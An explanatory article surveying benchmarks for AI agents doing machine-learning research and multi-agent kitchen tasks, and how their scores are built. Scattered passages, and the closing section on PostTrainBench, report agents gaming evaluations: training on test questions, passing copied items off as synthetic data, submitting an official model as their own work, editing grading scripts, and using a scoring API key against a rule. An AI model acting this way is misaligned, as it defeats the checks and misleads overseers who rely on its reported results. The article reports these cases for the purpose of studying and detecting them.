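# Benchmarks for AI agents on open-ended machine-learning research and multi-agent collaboration

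## What these benchmarks are and what makes a task open-ended

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so that researchers can compare AI systems on equal terms. Since 2023, researchers have built benchmarks in which language models do machine-learning research by writing code, running experiments and, in some cases, writing a scientific paper about the results. An older line of benchmarks, begun in 2019, requires two or more AI players to work together in a shared environment, often a simulated kitchen. Tasks of both kinds are open-ended because a good result, such as a better image classifier, a sound paper or a well-run kitchen, can take many forms, so the grader can't look up the answer as with a school arithmetic problem. The score therefore depends heavily on who or what judges the result, and by what standard.

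Much of the interest in the research benchmarks comes from forecasting. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, but that there is little evidence on whether they can do the open-ended part of it.

### One run, from instructions to score

In this field, an agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It takes a step, such as running a program, reads the result and chooses the next step. *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) contains 13 research tasks for agents. In one simple task, the agent has to improve a program that classifies the small images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset.

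The agent starts with a short description of the task and a folder of files. The description states the goal and the form of the answer, which is a file giving the model's predicted probability of each class for every test picture. The folder holds labeled training pictures, unlabeled test pictures, and a working training script. The script trains a simple neural network, and its accuracy is the baseline (the starting method or score that the agent has to improve on).

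The agent reads the script and makes an edit. It might raise the learning rate, which controls how far the network adjusts itself after each batch of examples, and save the changed script under a new name. Then it runs the script. The computer trains the network and returns whatever the script prints, including the accuracy after each pass through the data. The agent reads these figures, writes down what it makes of them and decides what to try next. Huang and colleagues write one turn of the loop as

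$$r_t, a_t = \mathrm{Agent}(s_{t-1}, m_{t-1}), \qquad s_t, o_t = \mathrm{Env}(s_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Update}(m_{t-1}, a_t, r_t, o_t)$$

where *s* is the state of the files, *m* the agent's memory, *r* its written reasoning, *a* the action it takes and *o* the output it gets back. The loop ends when the agent declares a final answer or reaches a limit on time or on the number of actions.

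The submission then goes to a verifier, a program that scores it automatically against a fixed measure. Here the verifier computes accuracy by comparing the agent's predictions with the true labels of the test pictures, which the agent never saw. Huang and colleagues count the run as a success if the result improves on the baseline by at least 10%. A single run is weak evidence of an agent's ability, because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. For this reason, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs several attempts per task and calls each one a trial.

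A language model on its own only produces text. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that turns this text into actions and gives the model tools, memory and a working procedure. The MLAgentBench scaffold lists the available tools, tells the model to write a reflection, a plan and a fact check before it names an action, and shows it its last three steps. One of the tools passes a long file to a separate language-model call and returns a summary. Any of these choices can change the outcome, so a score reflects both the model and the scaffold. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses one deliberately plain scaffold to compare the models behind it. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead runs each model in its developer's own harness where one exists, and relaunches agents for up to five rounds because early versions often stopped before they had a complete submission.

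Later benchmarks keep most of this arrangement but start from harder material. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) takes the code that accompanies a recent prize-winning or highlighted paper, removes the paper's proposed method, and leaves the datasets, evaluation scripts and older methods in place. The older methods serve as baselines, and the withheld method shows what human experts achieved, though an agent may do better. A task can also limit the agent's time and spending. For example, the agent has 12 hours and $10 of paid model use for a task on how a language model splits up materials-science text.

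### Two senses of "open-ended"

The CIFAR-10 task leaves the method open. The agent may change the network, the learning rate or the image processing, or rewrite the script from scratch, and there is no list of acceptable answers. But any two submissions can be ranked by a single number, without reading the code. Garikaparthi and colleagues use "open-ended" in this sense when they define a task as an open-ended research goal joined to a script that scores the result objectively. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) partly share this usage in *Open-Endedness Bench*, whose examples include beating a standing record and improving an algorithm whose best possible performance is unknown.

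Other tasks have no fixed standard of success, so people have to decide what a good result is before anyone can grade one. On MLR-Bench, the agent receives the topic description of a machine-learning conference workshop and has to submit a complete paper, for which no test set exists.

Into the Unknown contains tasks of both sorts. Its 15 problems are unpublished follow-ups that scientists, most of them connected with United States national laboratories, proposed to their own papers. In some, the agent must improve a metric fixed in advance, such as the number of random probes that a training method in computational chemistry needs. About half are exploratory, such as finding where a plasma simulation method breaks down or how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. For these, the agent must work out which experiment would answer the question before it runs anything, and no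 single metric shows whether it chose well. Kirgis and colleagues argue that much AI research is like this. An agent cannot develop a good set of hypotheses, or realise that it should start over, by improving a fixed score.

The border between the two can move. Lee and colleagues had each scientist fix a direction for the follow-up and then list the conditions that a successful paper must meet. The grader then judges whether the work is honest, complete, and meets the scientist's conditions, which are narrower questions than whether it is good science. Grading would not be feasible without this narrowing. It also makes the score depend on a human judgement about what matters, so an agent that misses a condition fails even if it finds something more interesting.

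Overcooked-AI shows both kinds of openness at once. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this simplified version of the video game Overcooked, now called Overcooked-AI. Two players put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, move the soup to a dish and serve it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, and any two teams can be ranked by their totals after 400 time steps. Judged by score alone, the task is open only in its methods.

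The total does not directly measure the quality of the teamwork. Carroll and colleagues use it only as a proxy for coordination, on the ground that a high total in their kitchen requires it. But a pair that passes onions across a counter in a smooth relay could get the same total as a pair in which one quick cook does nearly everything and the partner keeps out of the way. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection against several earlier benchmarks, on which one agent could finish a supposedly joint task alone. Even when both cooks are active, many distinct joint plans bring similar returns in the version of the kitchen that *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes, so much depends on which conventions the partners happen to share. Calling one of those plans better teamwork requires a definition of good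 teamwork. Sun and colleagues define it as making useful requests for help and answering them usefully, which is reasonable but is still a choice. The metrics in *DuoCook* (2026), a recent cooking benchmark on which one model directs both players, cover outcomes and valid commands and do not measure the quality of coordination directly.

### Three ways of judging

Measurement by a verifier is easy to repeat and does not depend on a grader's taste. Most of the effort goes into finding tasks that a program can score fairly. Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 conference papers, cut them to 90 with the help of a language model, and chose five by hand. They regard reliable grading as the main bottleneck to adding more. The score must also distinguish stronger agents from weaker ones. In the open kitchen of *Theory of Scene* (2026), where both agents can reach every station, almost every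 attempt ends with a delivered dish, so the useful measure is how many dishes a pair delivers in 50 steps. A verifier misses everything its score does not measure. Shi and colleagues note that hours without improvement can mean either a methodical elimination of dead ends or aimless thrashing. An agent can also raise its score without doing the work, for instance by editing the grading script or writing the desired result straight into the output, so Garikaparthi and colleagues run a second agent over the logs to check for this. A verifier can also reject good work, and Anthropic describes a model that failed an evaluation as written although it had found a better solution for the user.

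Where no such number exists, researchers often use a rubric, a written list of criteria with points or weights, and a model judge, a language model that grades the work, usually against a rubric. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, use rubrics to grade agents that try to reproduce published machine-learning papers from scratch. The criteria form a tree. The judge passes or fails each criterion at the lowest level, and each score above that is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. An agent that meets only the first of three criteria weighted 2, 1 and 1 therefore earns 50% for that branch. Each rubric took several weeks to write with one of the paper's authors. Grading an attempt by hand took an expert tens of hours, while a model judge cost about $66. Because the judge's grades may be wrong, Starace and colleagues compared them with those of human experts,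 and Chen and colleagues recruited ten experienced reviewers for the same purpose. Chen and colleagues' rubrics also require more judgment, since they call for scores on qualities such as novelty, soundness and significance. Garikaparthi and colleagues object that superficial novelty can sway a model judge and that its grades correlate poorly with how the work performs when someone runs it. Rubrics also give no credit for merits that their writers did not foresee.

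Expert review needs no list of criteria in advance, and it comes in two forms. In the first, a developer submits AI-written papers to a conference or workshop for blind peer review, which requires little effort from the developer. Kirgis and colleagues think such an acceptance proves little. Reviewers are overloaded and often know little about the exact question. When NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, gave the same papers to two committees, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that were accepted. Kirgis and colleagues instead use shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the research question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade its answer. These graders have spent months on the problem, but they know a machine wrote the answer and may prefer their own approach. The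 reviewing takes days of work from scarce experts, and the first such study covered two papers.

Kirgis and colleagues group verifiers and model judges together as automatic scoring against a narrow metric. Separating them helps when interpreting a score, because they fail in different ways. A verifier can accurately measure the wrong thing, while a model judge can misread the work even when its criterion is right. Some newer designs try to limit the judge to what it does well. Shi and colleagues, for example, have a language model select quotations from an agent's log and answer closed questions about them. Ordinary code then checks that every quotation appears in the log and computes the scores.

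### From one kitchen to open research problems

Carroll and colleagues built the earliest of these benchmarks, the simulated kitchen, in 2019 for agents that learn by trial and error, not for language models. In October 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced MLAgentBench, which they call the first benchmark for agents capable of machine-learning experimentation. Two months later *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023) added a language-model player to the kitchen, along with a chat channel that let a human partner write or speak to it. In 2025 Sun and colleagues divided the kitchen so that neither agent could reach all the equipment and only one of them knew the recipe. That same year, research tasks expanded from working on a single training script to reproducing a whole paper in PaperBench and writing a new one in MLR-Bench. *AgentWorld* (2026)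 replaced the kitchen with a simulated online game world that can hold up to 1,000 agents. Kirgis and colleagues in August 2026, and Lee and colleagues in October, gave agents questions that working researchers had not yet published an answer to.

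## Research tasks scored by a measured result

### How a task is built

A program can score a research task only if someone has already chosen a measure of success and set aside data to test on. Developers therefore build such tasks from problems that people have worked on before. Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests with prizes, was an obvious source because each contest has a dataset, a fixed measure and a ranking of entrants. Huang and colleagues (2023) took some of MLAgentBench's tasks from Kaggle, and *MLE-bench* (2024) uses only Kaggle contests. To select them, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues started with 5,673 finished contests, excluded the community-run ones because Kaggle checks their quality less strictly, reviewed the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75.

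Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret even after a contest ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues split off part of the public training data, usually a tenth, as a new test set, and checked that the contest's sample submission scored about the same on the old and new sets. The agent gets the contest's description and data, a machine with one graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip used to train neural networks) and up to 24 hours. It must submit a file of predictions, which it can check for validity on a local server as often as it likes. The server never returns a score, so the agent can't use it to tune its predictions to the test data.

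Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) built *MLRC-BENCH* from harder tasks, taken from competitions at machine-learning conferences. They looked for competitions that a standard algorithm or an exhaustive search over settings would not solve, and kept seven. In one, the agent has to predict rainfall from satellite data. In another, on machine unlearning, it has to make a trained image model forget part of its training data without damaging the rest of what it learned. As on MLAgentBench, the agent starts from a working baseline, but it may edit only the folder that holds the method, and the evaluation scripts are read-only.

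The agent measures its progress on a separate development set as it works, and the software saves a copy of the code after every change. When the agent finishes, Zhang and colleagues run the copy with the best development score once on the hidden test data. If the agent could instead try fifty variants on the test data and keep the one with the highest score, its result would partly reflect luck.

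Published papers are another source of tasks, and developers differ in how much of the paper's code they leave in place. Garikaparthi and colleagues remove only the paper's own method. To check that the remaining code was a fair test, they put the method back and confirmed that the results came close to the published scores. They also blocked 160 web addresses related to the papers and limited the agent's searches to pages from before October 2024. In *AIRS-Bench*, Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) supply no starting code. They take a problem, a dataset and a measure from a paper, and the agent has to write everything else. They built about 100 tasks this way and kept 20.

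Benchmark developers can also write the tasks themselves. *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2025), which the evaluation group METR first released in 2024, has seven environments written this way, six of them related to language models. Another benchmark with a measured score is PostTrainBench, in which the agent's only task is to train a language model further.

Each design also needs reference scores for a simple method and a good researcher, because a raw score such as 0.80 is hard to interpret without them.

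| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Tasks | Time and hardware | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Kaggle contests | 75 | 24 hours, one 24 GB GPU | the contest's final ranking |
| RE-Bench | written by hand | 7 | 2 to 32 hours in total, up to 640 GB of GPU memory | human experts at work on the same task |
| MLRC-Bench | conference competitions | 7 | 5 hours (10 for one task), one GPU of 16 or 48 GB | the supplied baseline and the top human entry |
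| ResearchGym | papers from 2025 | 5, with 39 sub-tasks | 12 hours and $10 of model use in the main runs, one GPU | the older methods and the withheld method |
| AIRS-Bench | published results | 20 | 24 hours, one H200 GPU | the worst score of any agent and the published best |

### Agents against competitors and experts

Chan and colleagues convert an agent's result on each contest's own measure into a medal by finding where the submission would have placed in the final ranking and applying Kaggle's rules. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% in contests with 1,000 or more teams, and in the top 40% in contests with fewer than 250. The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. A score near 100% would be extraordinary for a person, since only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests.

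In 2024 the best setup won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. It combined OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle contests. About one attempt in six ended without a valid submission, even though the agent could have checked its file at any time. The comparison with people slightly favors the agents, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, because many of the contests are old and an agent can use models and techniques that the original entrants didn't have.

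Old contests also have public solutions. Chan and colleagues forbid the agent to look these up or to write predictions from its own knowledge instead of training a model to make them. After each run, a second language model can inspect the logs for predictions the agent wrote itself, calls to another language model and attempts to reach unauthorized resources. Dolos, a plagiarism detector, then compares the agent's code with the 50 top public notebooks (shared pages of code) from the same contest. Chan and colleagues disqualify an attempt if its code is more than 60% similar to any notebook, and review it further.

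Both checks target copying during the run. A model that learned a winning approach in training and wrote it out in fresh code would probably pass them. That would still show some engineering skill, but would be weak evidence that the model could have found the approach itself.

Scores on MLE-bench have risen a great deal since 2024, but the newer claims are hard to compare with the original 16.9%. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports results for its agent on all 75 contests and claims the best result on the leaderboard in 33 of them. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medals in six of seven contests (85.71%), but its developers chose those seven from the 22 least complex and ran each only once. A high score on MLE-bench also doesn't guarantee success on research tasks. ML-Master, which Garikaparthi and colleagues describe as the best-performing system on MLE-bench, did poorly on their benchmark.

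In RE-Bench, Wijk and colleagues set time limits for both human experts and agents, whereas Kaggle rankings come from people who could work for as long as the contest lasted. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts at the seven environments, and agents attempted the same ones. With a total of two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents. At 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

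The agents made fast early progress but gained little from extra time, while the experts kept improving. Any claim that one group outperforms the other is therefore incomplete without a time limit. The eight-hour crossing point applies to models from 2024, so it doesn't establish the current boundary between agents and experts.

### Problems that call for a new method

Zhang and colleagues argue that Kaggle-style tasks rarely require research novelty, and they chose conference competitions to test for it. Their measure is how much of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry the agent closes:

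$$s' = \frac{s_{\text{agent}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{top human}} - s_{\text{baseline}}} \times 100\%$$

An agent that only matches the baseline scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. The best agent in the first tests, Google's gemini-exp-1206 in MLAgentBench's scaffold, closed 9.3% of the gap on average, counting only the best of its eight attempts at each task. Most of that average comes from rainfall prediction, where the agent closed 43.1% of the gap. It averaged under 4% on the other six tasks and ended below the baseline on two of them. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result is a starting point for the benchmark and weak evidence about current agents.

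A weak result like this could mean that the agents lacked good ideas or that they couldn't make good ideas work. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving GPT-4o ideas taken from strong papers and from the reports of top competitors. Its average fell from 5.4% to 3.5% with these ideas, but rose to 7.1% with ideas from a separate language-model system that reads the literature. This suggests that a good idea was not enough, though the differences are too small, over seven uneven tasks, to establish that human ideas do harm.

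Garikaparthi and colleagues ran a similar test on ResearchGym, giving an agent built on GPT-5 a short description of the original paper's method without the code. On a task about teaching an image classifier new categories without losing the old ones, the agent implemented the method faithfully but reached only 78.5% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the baseline supplied with the task. On a reinforcement-learning task, the agent understood the method, which generates artificial experience for another program to learn from, but its generator never produced any data. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution held the agent back more than ideas did. However, on the task of splitting up materials-science text, the description raised the agent's score to 83% of the published result, from 49% in its best run without the description.

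Zhang and colleagues found that a language model's innovation ratings for the agents' ideas correlated poorly with the performance of the resulting programs. The model may be a bad judge of ideas, or the agents may have coded good ideas badly, in which case even a perfect judge of ideas would have failed to predict the scores. The human-ideas test makes the second explanation plausible. Under either explanation, benchmark designers cannot substitute novelty ratings for running the code.

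Without hints, the GPT-5 agent made 15 full runs on ResearchGym, three for each task. It completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average and beat the strongest supplied baseline in one run. The task in that run was to explain which parts of a time series led a model to its prediction. The agent scored 0.589 on one measure, which also beat the withheld method's 0.463. On the task's other measure, however, the agent's best score was 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe a general gap between capability and reliability, since strong outcomes were outliers and the average over runs was often far below the baseline.

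### Beating a published result

Lupidi and colleagues, most of them at Meta, test whether an agent can beat the best published result. Five of their 20 tasks concern molecules and proteins. The others include answering questions, forecasting time series, classifying text, generating code and solving mathematical word problems. Besides the usual description and data, the agent receives the script that will score its predictions. It may use pretrained models from a public library, but it never sees the published score or the method behind it.

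They tested 14 combinations of a model and a scaffold and ran each at least ten times on every task. Only about 55% of submissions were valid, and an invalid one counts as zero. On 16 of the 20 tasks, no agent matched the published best. On four, an agent beat it in at least one run:

| Task | Published best | Agent | Published method | Agent's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy) | 0.905 | 0.931 | one language model, fine-tuned | two models, fine-tuned, and a small classifier that combines them |
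| Rating how similar two sentences are (rank correlation) | 0.85 | 0.89 | one model with a new training objective | a weighted average of three models |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (accuracy) | 0.85 | 0.88 | a model from the T5 family, fine-tuned in 2020 | a newer model, DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned |
| Forecasting ride-share data (average error, lower is better) | 1.185 | 1.153 | a general forecasting model that had not trained on this dataset | a network trained on this dataset |

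The right-hand columns help explain these wins. On the pronoun task, the agent did much the same as the earlier researchers, but with a better starting model. On the ride-share task, it trained on data that the published model's developers had deliberately left out to test how well a general forecaster would do on an unfamiliar dataset. The solution to the first task combined several models through a small classifier. Lupidi and colleagues call this solution original, but the technique has long been standard practice in data-science contests, and the earlier researchers had not used it.

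All four still improve the measured result and would be useful to an engineer who needed a good forecast. But the published best is only the best number anyone has reported, and it may not be very hard to beat on a dataset that few people are working on. Lupidi and colleagues say that keeping track of the best published results is harder than ever because there are so many papers and checking them takes a lot of resources.

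*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), a later study on the same tasks, reports that its agent reached 95.7% on a set of mathematical word problems, where the published best was 94.2%. The agent prompted an existing language model to answer each question ten times and took the most common answer. The questions have been public since 2021, so the language model may have been trained on them, and the verifier scores a remembered answer the same as a calculated one.

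### What a normalised score rewards

To summarize 20 tasks in one figure, a developer has to put accuracies, correlations and forecasting errors on a common scale. A normalised score does this by rescaling each raw result between two reference points. On AIRS-Bench the worst score that any agent got on the task becomes 0 and the published best becomes 1. Before rescaling, Lupidi and colleagues pass every score through a logarithm:

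$$\varphi(s) = -\log_{10}\left|s - s_{\text{opt}}\right|, \qquad NS = \frac{\varphi(s) - \varphi(s_{\text{worst}})}{\varphi(s_{\text{best}}) - \varphi(s_{\text{worst}})}$$

Here *s* is the agent's score and *s*<sub>opt</sub> is the best score the measure allows, such as 1 for accuracy or 0 for an error. The transformed score φ goes up by 1 each time the distance between *s* and *s*<sub>opt</sub> shrinks to a tenth of its previous value.

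Take an invented task on which the worst agent has an accuracy of 0.50, the published best is 0.90 and a perfect score is 1.00. An agent reaches 0.80. The remaining distances are 0.50 for the worst agent, 0.10 for the published best and 0.20 for this agent, so their values of φ are 0.301, 1.000 and 0.699. The normalised score is

$$NS = \frac{0.699 - 0.301}{1.000 - 0.301} = \frac{0.398}{0.699} \approx 0.57$$

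A linear scale between the same two points would give (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75. The agent has closed three quarters of the accuracy gap but still makes twice as many errors as the published method, and the logarithmic scale gives more weight to errors.

The transform gives more credit for progress near the optimum. In the invented task, going from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.14 to the normalised score and going from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 0.43, whereas each step adds 0.25 on the linear scale. Lupidi and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that going from 0.99 to 0.999 is as significant as going from 0.9 to 0.99, since each removes nine tenths of the remaining error. This fits much of machine learning, where the last few errors are usually the hardest to remove. It fits less well when some labels in the data are wrong, because the formula still measures distance from 1.00, a score that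 no method can then reach without cheating.

The choice of scale can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents attempt two tasks with the same reference points as before. The first scores 0.80 on both, while the second matches the published best of 0.90 on one and scores 0.68 on the other. The first agent wins on the linear scale, with an average of 0.75 against 0.73, but the second wins on the logarithmic scale, 0.64 to 0.57. A benchmark developer who cares about occasional excellence would therefore prefer the logarithm, but it might not suit one who wants dependable assistants.

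Other developers use different reference points, which can matter even more. Zhang and colleagues measure from the supplied baseline. Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's score by the published one. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a study of 25 scientific tasks, gives the percentage change from the baseline. If the baseline in the invented task has an accuracy of 0.70, and the published best is also the top human entry, the same submission looks like this:

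| Scale | Calculation for an accuracy of 0.80 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIRS-Bench | logarithm, from the worst agent to the published best | 0.57 |
| Linear, same reference points | (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) | 0.75 |
| MLRC-Bench | (0.80 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70) | 50% |
| ResearchGym | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.89 |
| *Automating ML for Science* | (0.80 − 0.70) / 0.70 | +14% |

The ratio used for ResearchGym is the easiest to misread, because the untouched baseline would already get 0.78. On the image-classification task, the GPT-5 agent's best score on one measure was 86.0, compared with 91.7 for the baseline and 92.5 for the withheld method. The agent's ratio is 0.93, which sounds close to the withheld method. Zhang and colleagues' formula would give about −695%, because the agent fell below the baseline by about seven times the gap between the baseline and the withheld method. Garikaparthi and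 colleagues point out that many of their ratios above 0.9 still represent scores below the baseline.

Zhang and colleagues' scale has the opposite weakness, since one very low score can dominate an average. When they compared five models in the same scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had or tied for the best score on four of the seven tasks. But it scored −94.7% on machine unlearning, which lowered its average to −5.2%, the worst of the five. Its average over the other six tasks is 9.7%, almost the same as the 9.9% of the winning Gemini model. Lupidi and colleagues avoid such extremes by setting zero at the worst score that any agent obtained, but this makes an agent's score depend on which other agents were tested. If a very poor agent with an accuracy of 0.20 is added to the invented task, the score of the agent with an accuracy of 0.80 rises from 0.57 to 0.67.

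In the original AIRS-Bench tests, the best agent averaged 0.40. By August 2026, Foster and colleagues' agent averaged 0.684, and 0.729 when a language model helped it choose which candidate programs to run. The large increase probably reflects real improvement, but Foster and colleagues used a newer model and also changed how the agent checks its own candidates during the search, so the two figures don't isolate the effect of better models. The 0.729 is an average over logarithms of the remaining error, including a few results above 1 and a zero for every failed run, so it doesn't mean that the agent does 73% of what researchers can do.

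### What a verifier cannot see

In all of these benchmarks, someone else chooses the question and the way to measure an answer before the agent starts. In FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, the agent does part of that work. According to Radar Digital's news report *FrontierML*, the benchmark has 25 open problems, such as training a language model without backpropagation, the usual method for adjusting a neural network. The agent has 12 hours with H100 GPUs, collections of papers and datasets, and tools for making artificial data. It doesn't see the criteria for the final evaluation, so it must work out how to measure its own progress and how far to trust those measurements.

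Of five models tested, Claude Fable 5.2 did best with an average normalised score of 0.523, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. None reached the startup's threshold for high performance on any problem. The 0.523 can't be compared with the 0.729 on AIRS-Bench because the two scores use different reference points. Because the startup wrote the test and set the target, the result would be more convincing if outside researchers repeated it. Synthetic Sciences announced the release of 15 of the problems with full records of the agents' work, so researchers can begin to do this.

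Even here, people chose the 25 problems. Deciding which questions deserve an answer is a large part of research, and a verifier can't test that skill, because its measure exists only once someone has judged the question worthwhile. For the 75 contests in MLE-bench, sponsors made that judgment and put up $1.95 million in prizes. Some of the researchers on Kirgis and colleagues' study raise this as a general objection in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, where they call such benchmarks helpful but limited to narrow, verifiable tasks. Much useful research does consist of improving an agreed number, and an agent that did this cheaply would speed up the field, though someone would still have to choose what to measure.

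A verifier's score also doesn't show whether a method is new, because a new algorithm and a familiar one with better settings can reach the same accuracy. Finding out requires reading what the agents wrote, and two groups who did this found little variety. In *Automating ML for Science*, four leading agents worked on 25 scientific problems, with eight H200 GPUs and 12 hours for each run. They mostly used the same general machine-learning techniques and rarely devised anything specific to the problem.

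Garikaparthi and colleagues compared the central ideas across runs on ResearchGym, where the instructions leave the approach open and encourage the agent to search the literature. In more than 20 runs on the image-classification task, the agents gave their methods names such as SACL, CoSiLoRA and ELoRA, but every method combined a small set of added weights for the new categories with a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to the old ones. Garikaparthi and colleagues think the agents often took this approach from the baseline code they were given and made small changes to it. The runs' scores differed, so someone who saw only the results table could have thought each run tried a separate new idea.

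## Training a language model as the task

On ResearchGym, the agents mostly made small changes to code that came with the task. Evaluators have also built tasks with little or no starting code, in which the agent has to produce a whole language model, much as an AI company does. The company first trains a network to predict text (pretraining). This produces a base model, which can continue a piece of writing but often fails to answer a question. Further training (post-training) then turns the base model into a useful assistant.

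Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) chose post-training as the task for *PostTrainBench* because standard tests of language models measure its effect directly. They knew of no earlier benchmark that tested it, although it had brought large gains in reasoning, tool use and following instructions. In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for tasks of this size. They argue that if a benchmark fixes most of the software, a strong agent can do little except adjust settings and cannot find a bigger improvement elsewhere.

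### From base model to exam score

In PostTrainBench, the agent has 10 hours to train a base model for a given exam, using one H100 GPU and internet access. It gets no starter code or training data. The four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) are small, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The seven exams cover mathematics, science, programming, calling software functions, creative writing and health advice. The agent may not train on the exam's test questions, alter the scoring software or submit a different model.

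In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to prepare Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model completes short Python functions from written descriptions. The agent first tested the base model on 20 problems, and it solved none. The agent then searched the web for a known collection of programming exercises, wrote a training script, and added a filter to remove exercises that resembled HumanEval problems.

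The agent's first attempt at training used about 203,000 examples and would have taken nearly 15 hours. The command timed out at 38%, when the agent had less than four hours left. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished the training and found that a missing configuration file was keeping the new model from loading. That model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. A final round of training on 30,000 examples raised the figure to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model use.

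The method here was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on questions paired with good answers until it produces similar answers. When a run ends, Rank and colleagues score the submitted model on the exam. A model judge also checks the agent's code for signs of cheating, and a flagged run gets the untrained base model's score.

### What the PostTrainBench scores measure

With four base models and seven exams, an agent has 28 combinations to attempt. Rank and colleagues average each exam over the four base models and then combine the exams with weights:

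$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

The official score is the score achieved by the developers' own post-trained versions of the same models. An exam gets more weight if official post-training raised its score by less, so closing half the gap between the base and official scores adds the same amount to the overall score on every exam.

The base models score 7.5% overall and the official versions 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached 9.9% as an agent. Opus 4.5 reached 17.1% two months later, and Opus 4.6 led the published results in March 2026 with 23.2%, closing 36% of the gap between the base models and the official versions. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and 5.5, so the 23.2% is weak evidence of the limit today.

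The exam scores behind that figure vary widely. In the table, "with examples" means the prompt gave the untrained base model a few solved questions before each new one, which shows the expected answer format.

| Exam | Base model | Base model with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
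| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Ten hours of training by the best agent therefore raised the score by about five points more than giving the untrained model a handful of solved examples. That lead comes entirely from function calling. On the other six exams together, the untrained model with examples scores slightly higher. Opus 4.6 closed about 60% of the gap on GPQA, but this only brought the score roughly to the level of random guessing, which is about 25% on this multiple-choice exam. The base models score far below that because they often fail to give an answer in the required form.

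Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach the 30% range fairly easily by teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers. Reaching 50% or more would probably take reinforcement learning (training on rewards for correct answers), distillation from a stronger model, or something new.

In a few cases, an agent beat the official version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own release. But Google was building a general assistant, while the agent only had to train the model for one benchmark. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes the combined score as a measure of broad post-training competence. That is a fair description of what the agent needs, since it has to handle seven benchmarks. But each model it trains only has to do well on one, so the score doesn't measure whether the agent can balance many abilities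 in a single model, which is a large part of a laboratory's job.

### Training on the exam

When Rank and colleagues extended their tests to more agents, the judge flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 included all 448 GPQA questions ten times in its training data, with a code comment giving overfitting as the aim. Opus 4.6 copied particular function-calling questions and their answers into data it labeled synthetic. In another run, it copied programming problems and changed only their names, by adding a suffix. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts at training, submitted the developer's official model as its own work.

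Some violations look unplanned. Rank and colleagues had to give the agents an API key for OpenAI's models for scoring, and they forbade any other use of it. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted the rule about two and a half hours into one run. At around hour seven, after repeated failures, it used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context window.

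Opus 4.6 had both the best score and the most flags for cheating, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues infer that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but their results give this only mixed support. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best score and no flags, while two of the weaker agents cheated often.

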